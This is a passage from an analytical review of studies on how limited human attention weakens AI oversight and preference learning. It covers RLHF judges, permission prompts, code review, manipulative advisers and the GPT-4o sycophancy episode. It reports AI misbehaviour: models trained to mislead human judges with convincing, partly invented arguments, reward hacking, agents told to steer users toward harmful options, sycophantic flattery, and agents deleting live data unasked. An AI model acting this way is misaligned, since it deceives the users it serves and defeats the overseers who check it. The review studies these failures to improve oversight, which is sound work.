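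Researchers had one language model play two readers. They instructed the "rational" reader to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and the "behavioral" reader to show six biases, such as anchoring on the first information received and overestimating its own accuracy. Both readers answered 363 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination with the help of an analysis by another model. To hold the facts constant, the researchers extracted factual claims from one model's analyses, rewrote them neutrally, and gave the same claims to every model that wrote an analysis.

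| Model that wrote the analysis | Rational reader correct | Biased reader correct | Readers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.1% | 84.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.1% | 74.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 76.8% | 71.0% | 16.0% |

For the strongest models, the wording made almost no difference. With GPT-5.1, the two readers disagreed on about four questions out of 363. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they disagreed on about 53, and when only one of them was right, it was usually the rational reader. When the models chose the facts as well as the wording, the readers' disagreement rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.1, and the rational reader was more accurate for all eight models tested. A model's choice of facts may therefore matter more than its wording, at least for the stronger models.

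Cheng and colleagues conclude from the controlled test that wording alone can change decisions, but the rational reader's results cast doubt on this. If every analysis contained the same facts, a rational reader should have done about equally well with all of them. Instead, its accuracy ranged from 75% to 94% depending on the writer, a much larger difference than any gap between the two readers. The weaker models may have left out or distorted some of the claims, or their mistaken conclusions may have misled the rational reader too.

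The biased reader also had instructions to rely heavily on the other model's recommendation, so it would follow more bad advice from a weak model even if the wording were neutral. Comparing the two readers on neutral versions of the same advice would show how much of the gap comes from wording.

A separate check on the simulated readers gave discouraging results. The researchers wrote 60 simple clinical decisions in neutral wording and in six versions designed to trigger particular biases, then had a language model label whether each reader's reasoning showed the relevant bias. With neutral wording, it labelled the biased reader as biased in 91% of cases and the rational reader in 87%. With the slanted wording, the rational reader's rate fell to between 69% and 86%. Either the rational reader was often biased or the labels were often wrong. Cheng and colleagues describe the two readers as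 probes rather than reproductions of human decision-making, and they also ran an experiment with medically trained participants.

### Readers who take in every word

Another problem with using a language model to play a person with limited attention is that the model processes the whole text. Instructions can make it give too much weight to the first paragraph, but it still reads the fourth, which a tired doctor may never reach. The biased medical reader therefore resembles someone who misjudges information more than it resembles someone who misses it. A line drawing attention to a neglected fact might help the doctor much more than it helps the simulated reader.

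Removing the information is a better way to simulate someone missing it. The driving experiments hid vehicles from the driving program, and the booking experiment hid the tool's error from the user. But then the programmer has to decide what people miss, which is what a system needs to learn from real people. If designers don't realise that people overlook fees on the second page, their simulated shopper will notice every fee, and an assistant tested on it will look safe.

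## Experiments with human judges, overseers and users

Experiments with people can show what they miss, as long as the researchers have another way of knowing the right answer. For this, researchers have used test questions, measured angles, a planted dangerous command and products designed to be bad buys. It is still hard to tell why someone went wrong. A judge who accepts a false answer may have overlooked the flaw, but she may also have trusted the system, lacked the skill to recognise the flaw, or not cared enough to look.

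### Judges with three minutes to read

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a system's mistakes harder to catch. They used two language models of about 7 billion parameters, which were small even then. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

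People then checked outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 judges (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between the judges themselves.

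| Training reward | Wrong outputs that judges accepted | Share of all judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

The paper's abstract gives the rises in the first and last rows as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases, while the models' correctness barely changed.

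The reading judges' overall error rate rose to a level no better than guessing, which greater leniency alone can't explain. About half the model's answers were right, so more lenient judges would have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and their error rate would have stayed about the same.

Low motivation is a poor explanation for the change. The reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with everything.

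Judges' attention was limited in the reading task, where they had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of a passage in that time and have to rely on the model's argument for much of the rest. After training, the model's arguments had fewer contradictions and more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

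Skill probably matters more for programming. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow, so judges relied on their own tests instead, which the programs often passed. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or compare judges of different ability, so their results can't separate the effects of time and skill.

The researchers also checked whether training itself was the cause. When they rewarded correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

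### A flaw in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for the reading experiment and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the story. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it.

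Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original version's reward hacking (reward rising while accuracy falls) disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the hacking.

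Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and tested only one of the three versions. In the programming version, the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large. They also report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

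Wen and colleagues' human data still show that people accepted more mistakes from these particular models after training. But the data are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and even weaker evidence about the far larger models of 2026.

However, the flaw makes the experiment more relevant to limited attention. A reward model without access to the story is an extreme case of a judge who reads the argument and checks nothing. Training with that judge made the model more convincing but not more accurate. When both the model and the judge had access to the story, answering correctly was apparently the easiest way to get a higher reward.

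### Judges who defend a choice they didn't make

Even judges who read both answers may not retain much of what they read. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of chatbot responses, pick the better one and explain their choice on the next page. In four of each worker's trials, that page showed the rejected response under a heading saying the worker had selected it. Workers reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 workers never reported one.

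In one of these trials, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose the response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

People who didn't report a swap may still have noticed it. Some wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, and nine who had reported nothing described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or decided complaining wasn't worth the trouble on a paid task. The second page showed only one response, with no way to look back at the other, so it tested memory more than attention at the moment of choice. Ordinary labelling sites don't swap answers, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

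Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A rate this close to chance doesn't show whether the differences between the options were small or hidden.

Wu also tested the effect of bad labels by swapping some labels before training reward models on them. Swapping 10% at random reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Swapping 30%, all on the pairs hardest to tell apart, nearly destroyed the reward signal. The second test overstates the harm from inattention alone, because a judge who can't see a difference will pick the worse answer only about half the time. Swapping every label on these pairs would be more realistic if the worse answers also looked better.

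### What response times and gaze reveal

Choices alone can't show whether a difference is small or hard to see, so Xing looked at how people behave while choosing. The data came from a vision experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other, on a scale from 0 to 3.

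Each person's measured attention multiplier, β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a difference of 1, the least sensitive person would pick the better bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. The minimum number of labels a learner needs depends on the square of β, so for very small differences, one label from the most sensitive person is worth about 36 from the least sensitive.

Xing points out that β combines attention with effort and eyesight, so this sixfold range doesn't measure attention alone. Someone with poor eyesight could stare at the bars and still have a low β, and an assistant that urged her to concentrate wouldn't help.

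Response times contained information that the choices didn't. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better, as one would expect when large differences favour the left bar as often as the right. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

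This is weak evidence, since telling four possible sizes apart can take up to two bits. But it adds up over many choices, and unlike more labels, it comes from outside the equation that mixes attention and value. Annotation platforms typically record response times already.

Response times could still mislead a learner about the differences that matter most. People could see both bars, and they slowed down when the choice was visibly close. The choice looks easy to the phone user who misses Plan X's fee, so she would probably decide quickly. A learner that took speed as a sign of a large difference would then become more confident in the wrong answer. In Wu's experiment, too, people who didn't report a swap spent about as long on their explanations as people defending their real choice.

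Gaze is also linked to choice. For a given difference between the bars, each extra second looking at one bar went with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. When the bars are equally good, that takes the probability from 50% to about 71%. In Xing's theory, this looks like a default. The experiment only observed where people looked, so they may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it. If looking does sway people, a page could change their choices by holding their eyes on one option.

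The task had an objectively right answer, and people had no reason to prefer one bar to another. Judges of chatbot answers also have to read, remember and decide what matters to them. Xing's results show that response times can contain useful information about judgment, but someone would have to test whether this holds for preferences between long answers.

### Overseers who approve commands

An overseer has to find a rare problem among many harmless actions. Real approval records can't measure how well she does this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably safe. An experimenter can test her by planting a prompt that she should refuse.

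Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command didn't run it.

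The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. With this many testers, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
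| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and about 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding a human reviewer like these testers to the automated check would therefore have raised the total caught from 89% to just under 90%. People were least useful where the automated check failed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise.

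Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason they approved so many, because they approved about 83% even early on.

The decline has several possible explanations. For example, people may get tired, or they may learn from experience that prompts are harmless. Suppose an overseer starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are and updates only on what she sees. After five harmless prompts, a standard estimation rule gives a one in seven chance that the next one is dangerous. After fifty, the chance is one in 52. Even an alert overseer might then stop reading commands, just as the rationally inattentive phone user skipped the small print when a hidden fee seemed unlikely enough.

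A break might restore a tired overseer's attention, but it wouldn't change the mind of one who has concluded that the prompts are harmless. She would need evidence that dangerous commands do occur, or a system that sent her only doubtful commands.

The early and late testers may also have been different kinds of people. Anthropic does not report how many were in each group, or whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach fifty prompts, the late group would contain more careless testers, even if nobody's attention had declined. An experimenter could reduce this problem by controlling how many prompts each person sees. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which every participant supervises the same 18 actions by an assistant, but her group determines how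 many she must approve herself.

### How far the testers resemble real overseers

The testers had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment could do serious damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners manage permissions, found that they watch agents more or less closely depending on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. People might therefore catch more than 13.6% on real projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

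Some participants may not have known that the command was dangerous. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart from the post, which the software developer Willison discusses on his weblog. Software testing can be done without knowing what every command does. Someone who reads a command carefully but doesn't understand it lacks the skill to judge it, and will approve it as readily as someone who never looked.

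The approval prompt may also omit information the overseer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that these prompts usually show a command rather than its effects on the user's files, so even an expert may not know what she is approving. This problem is less likely in Anthropic's test because Anthropic describes the commands it planted as clearly dangerous, but it doesn't report whether the testers agreed when they looked again. Asking them afterwards would have been a simple way to distinguish those who missed the danger from those who couldn't recognise it.

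Another way to isolate attention is to give everyone the same facts and vary only how they are arranged. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) does this with two of its four interfaces for reviewing an agent's actions. One lists the facts chronologically, and the other links the same facts to their combined consequences. If a reviewer misses a problem when using the first interface but would have caught it with the second, she had the information but failed to put it together.

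Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in a post explaining why it was making auto mode the default, a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their decisions, which gives some protection against bias in the data, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to publish. The post gives no figure for how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment. That figure matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking all commands.

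These doubts affect the exact figures more than their direction. Even if real overseers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would approve about 59% of such commands. The experiment is good evidence that a person's approval can mean very little when prompts are frequent and the stakes seem low, but much weaker evidence that tiredness is the reason.

### Users whose adviser has a hidden aim

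A user who asks for advice also depends on which information the adviser gives her. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 233 people consulted agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each person dealt with either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend.

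Three scenarios involved choosing a product, and three involved responding to an emotional problem. Each described an imaginary user's needs and offered four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would later exceed the budget. The harmful responses to emotional problems included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself.

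Sabour and colleagues had participants rate all four options, talk to an agent for at least ten turns, then rate the options again. They assigned each participant one of three agents. A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options. A third agent had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants' preferred option changed.

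| Decision | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral agent instead of 28.3%. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because it fits the paper's overall financial rate of 49.4%. With either figure, the hidden instruction had a large effect. It raised harmful changes by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision, and the list of tactics made almost no further difference.

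Manipulation did not cause every harmful change. In financial decisions, people advised by the neutral agent moved to a harmful option almost as often as they moved to the best one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the underlying model may have influenced people even when the agent had no hidden aim. Some participants may also have started with only weak preferences, since they were choosing for someone who didn't exist.

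Limited attention could explain part of the effect. The cheap product with later fees is similar to Plan X, and an agent that keeps talking about the low initial price could lead someone to forget the fees. Sabour and colleagues classify about 23% of the replies from the agent given a list of tactics as diversion in the financial scenarios, against 14% in the emotional ones. But these figures measure only what the agent tried, and the other manipulative agent did just as well without the list.

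Sabour and colleagues found false information in about 4% of that agent's financial replies. A user who took in every word would still be misled if she believed a made-up claim, and might be misled more than someone who skipped it.

Trust probably matters too. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people who spoke to the manipulative agent described it as helpful, as did 79% of those who spoke to the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Without being asked, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of a hidden motive. People who trusted AI more made somewhat more harmful financial choices, but this link was weak enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a link with low self-esteem was stronger, though less confident people may defer more rather than notice less.

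Like the coding testers, participants had little motivation to choose carefully, because they spent no money and didn't have to live with their choices. It was easy and harmless to agree with an adviser that recommended a fitness tracker for an imaginary shopper over ten turns. People might resist more if they were spending their own money, or less over months of conversation with an assistant they had come to rely on. One short experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

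Sabour and colleagues told the agents to manipulate people, so their experiment doesn't show that assistants do this on their own. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned from ratings alone to mislead users, but those users were simulated. Sabour and colleagues' experiment gives evidence of how real users react, at least when little is at stake.

A small addition to the experiment would help separate the effects of attention and trust. After the conversation, the experimenters could show half the participants one neutral line giving the total cost of each product, including later fees. If many of them changed their minds, the agent had probably succeeded by keeping them from noticing the fees. If they kept to its recommendation after seeing the totals, they either trusted the agent more than the figures or didn't mind what an imaginary shopper would pay.

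## Evidence from deployed systems

When people use AI systems for their own work, companies can record millions of their choices. These records can show how someone responds to the ten-thousandth prompt on a project they care about, or what a company does when its engineers can't keep up with their AI tools. Experiments can't easily show either, though they can measure how often people miss a dangerous command planted by the experimenter. But with records of real use, usually nobody knows what the right choice was, and because people decide for themselves which tools to use and how, it is hard to tell why they acted as they did.

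### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds around every loop of models would add up to zero, apart from random variation. Xing split the observed log odds into a part that fits such scores and a cyclic remainder. The remainder was 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size.

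Chance alone creates some cycles, because about 200 votes give only a rough estimate of how often one model beats another. Xing estimated how much by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score, and simulating the same number of votes on each pair 2,000 times. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely exceeded 3.5%. A share as large as the observed 4.2% would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), so a single score per model probably doesn't explain these votes.

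The misfit is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing's rough correction for noise reduces this to 0.0013. The corrected loss is about what would result if the predicted win rates were typically off by two percentage points. In the example of the three physics solutions, where the fit put the wrong answer first, the loss was about 0.06 bits. No single loop of three models stood out, given how many loops Xing examined.

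The result also depends on how one treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06), and when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes, it was no longer significant. Xing suggests that the ties are uninformative and dilute the pattern. That is plausible, but some ties may come from voters who missed a real difference. Leaving them out would then discard the votes most affected by limited attention.

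Even if the cycles are real, voters may have been paying full attention. Suppose model A is best at coding, followed by B and then C. In writing the order is B, C, A, and in maths it is C, A, B. If a third of the prompts are of each kind and voters always pick the better reply, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The analysis also covers only the pairs the platform chose to compare. Repeating the analysis for one kind of prompt would help, but would need many more votes.

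In an earlier study, *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) tested rational inattention on public records of about 140,000 YouTube videos from 2007 to 2015. They treated all the viewers of a category, such as gaming or news, as a single decision-maker. In their model, this decision-maker tries to learn whether a video has passed 10,000 views after a day, and chooses how much to comment and whether to like or dislike it.

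In 10 of the 18 categories, viewers' behaviour met Caplin and Dean's two conditions for being consistent with some cost of attention. Only two categories passed with the cost that most models of rational inattention use. The fitted model predicted commenting with 83% accuracy. But Hoiles and colleagues estimated the viewers' rewards from the same data, which makes the test much easier to pass. A crowd could also pass it without any member weighing the cost of attention.

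### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably routine.

The approval rate alone can't show how many dangerous commands users catch. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and users refuse nothing else. Someone who catches every dangerous command approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, approves 99.99%. If dangerous commands were this rare, real users who refuse 3% of prompts would be refusing many harmless commands, perhaps because they wanted the agent to try something else.

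Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

The figure for plans shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. It may also mean that they read plans more carefully than commands, which would make sense because a mistake in a plan can waste an hour of work. But users would probably reject more plans even if they read both equally carefully. A plan contains many decisions, so there is more to disagree with, and rejecting a plan may just be how a user asks for a revision.

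Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want to review commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users accepted commands before the agent wrote them, so they can't have checked them first. Some may have had a good reason, such as working on a disposable machine. The 97% also excludes every command that these settings let through, so it is weak evidence about the people who wanted the fewest interruptions.

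Anthropic also took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

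This is more useful than an approval rate because it concerns harm that got past the user. But auto mode was optional, so its users may have differed from the others in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would be lower there even if the two modes were equally safe.

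Real examples of dangerous commands are also scarce. For the earlier post's test set, Anthropic found only 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Such an action enters the records only if someone notices it, so such a set will tend to leave out those that everybody missed.

### Code review when output doubles

Software companies keep detailed records of another kind of approval, code review. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on or approve before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period,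 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

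This is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of attention. The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Someone who measured only how much reviewing people did would miss the increase in unreviewed code.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) declined slightly. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same code repository. The merge rate was also nearly flat, but this is weak evidence of quality because the review that determines what gets merged had become less thorough.

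Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after a change is in use. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews had never caught many bugs. But a team only reverts a change when someone notices a problem, and a security hole or code that is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues say their measures would miss such faults. The results could therefore reflect more efficient review, a buildup of unnoticed problems, or both.

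A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Human review also declined partly because the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. And reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code carelessly. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

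This suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each item because there were more items to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all pull requests, including those with no detectable AI involvement, and the paper suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention. However, undetected AI-written code may make up a growing share of the apparently human-written code. The share of non-AI pull requests that got a formal review also stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap.

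*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from people. Both findings can be true if a few pull requests attract long discussions and most attract none.

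Review rates also depend on how researchers count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates rates for each project separately, so that the largest projects don't dominate. In the median project, almost no pull requests were merged without review, whether people or agents wrote them. Projects that did skip some reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Reviewers in these projects may be saving their attention for riskier changes, as people with limited attention should. A low review rate is therefore worrying only if people are skipping review of the wrong changes, which the rate alone can't show.

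### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media users also face more material than they can read, but an algorithm ranks it for them. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. An angry reply counted as engagement, so writing one could lead the algorithm to show a user more tweets like the one that angered her.

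Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, then showed users both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see others like each tweet.

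Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. People can therefore spend more time on a site while valuing what they see hardly any more than before, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit doesn't show that it served them badly in general. The clearest conflict between engagement and what users said they wanted was over politics.

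Milli and colleagues also made a third set of tweets for each user from the ten she rated highest. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards her opponents hardly changed, so some of what looks like an automatic reaction may be something people also want on reflection.

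The gap between engagement and ratings has several possible causes. People may react to provocative tweets before considering whether they want to see them, or they may enjoy political arguments but not like to admit it in a survey. The survey also made them consider tweets they might have scrolled past, so it can't show which ones they would have noticed. A user who said she wanted more tweets like a false one may not have known it was false. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the size of the effects might differ in the whole population.

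### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An episode in 2025 showed how training a chatbot directly on users' ratings can go wrong in deployment. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

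OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, adds that these ratings had weakened the influence of other reward models.

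According to the same summary, OpenAI asked the update's testers to focus on tone and style and did not tell them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users responded well in trials that compared it with the existing version, and this persuaded the company to release it. The testers' unease turned out to be a better warning than the trials, which measured whether users liked the replies and so were bound to favor a model that had learned to please them.

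This is real-world support for what Williams and colleagues found when they trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the explanation comes from OpenAI, and only OpenAI could test it properly, by training the same model with and without the ratings. Limited attention may also have been only part of the problem. Someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up may recognize it and enjoy it. But she can't easily judge from one reply whether its advice is good, or how months of constant agreement will affect her.

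Users complained quickly, probably because the new behaviour was widespread and obvious. A model that misled only a few susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did, might not have caused a public outcry, so users who caught this update might still miss a more selective one.

OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when a user likes a reply at first and later regrets it, but it won't help if she never finds out what was wrong. For example, a user who follows a chatbot's bad financial advice and blames the market for her losses may stay satisfied with the chatbot.

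## Methods designed for limited human attention

Because people miss things, a developer can try to learn more from each choice, ask for fewer choices, help people notice more before they choose, or change how the options appear. Researchers have worked on all four, but they have tested the first two mostly with simulated people.

### Learning from how long people take

A choice shows which option someone preferred but not by how much. Her speed can help with that, because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing two options gathers noisy evidence until it favours one of them strongly enough. On average the evidence moves at speed v, the difference in value between the options. She picks the first option when the evidence reaches a and the second when it reaches −a, so a measures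 her caution. The model implies

probability of choosing the first option = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is noisy rationality again, with β equal to 2a. The term tanh(av) is her average choice when the first option counts as +1 and the second as −1. Dividing her average choice by her average decision time therefore gives v/a, the strength of her preference relative to her caution.

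*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built a learning method on this ratio. The method calculates the ratio for each pair of options a person has compared, then uses linear regression to estimate how much she values each feature of the options. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) worked out how precise such estimates are when there are many labels. Its formulas imply the values in the last column of this table, which is for one pair of options and a caution of 1.

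| Difference in value | Choices of the better option | Average decision time | Labels needed using choices alone, for each one needed using times too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Response times help most in inferring preferences when those preferences are strong. In 100 choices between two options, a person whose utilities for them differ by 2 picks the worse option about twice, and a person whose utilities differ by 4 almost never does. The two people are hard to tell apart by their choices alone, but the second decides about twice as fast.

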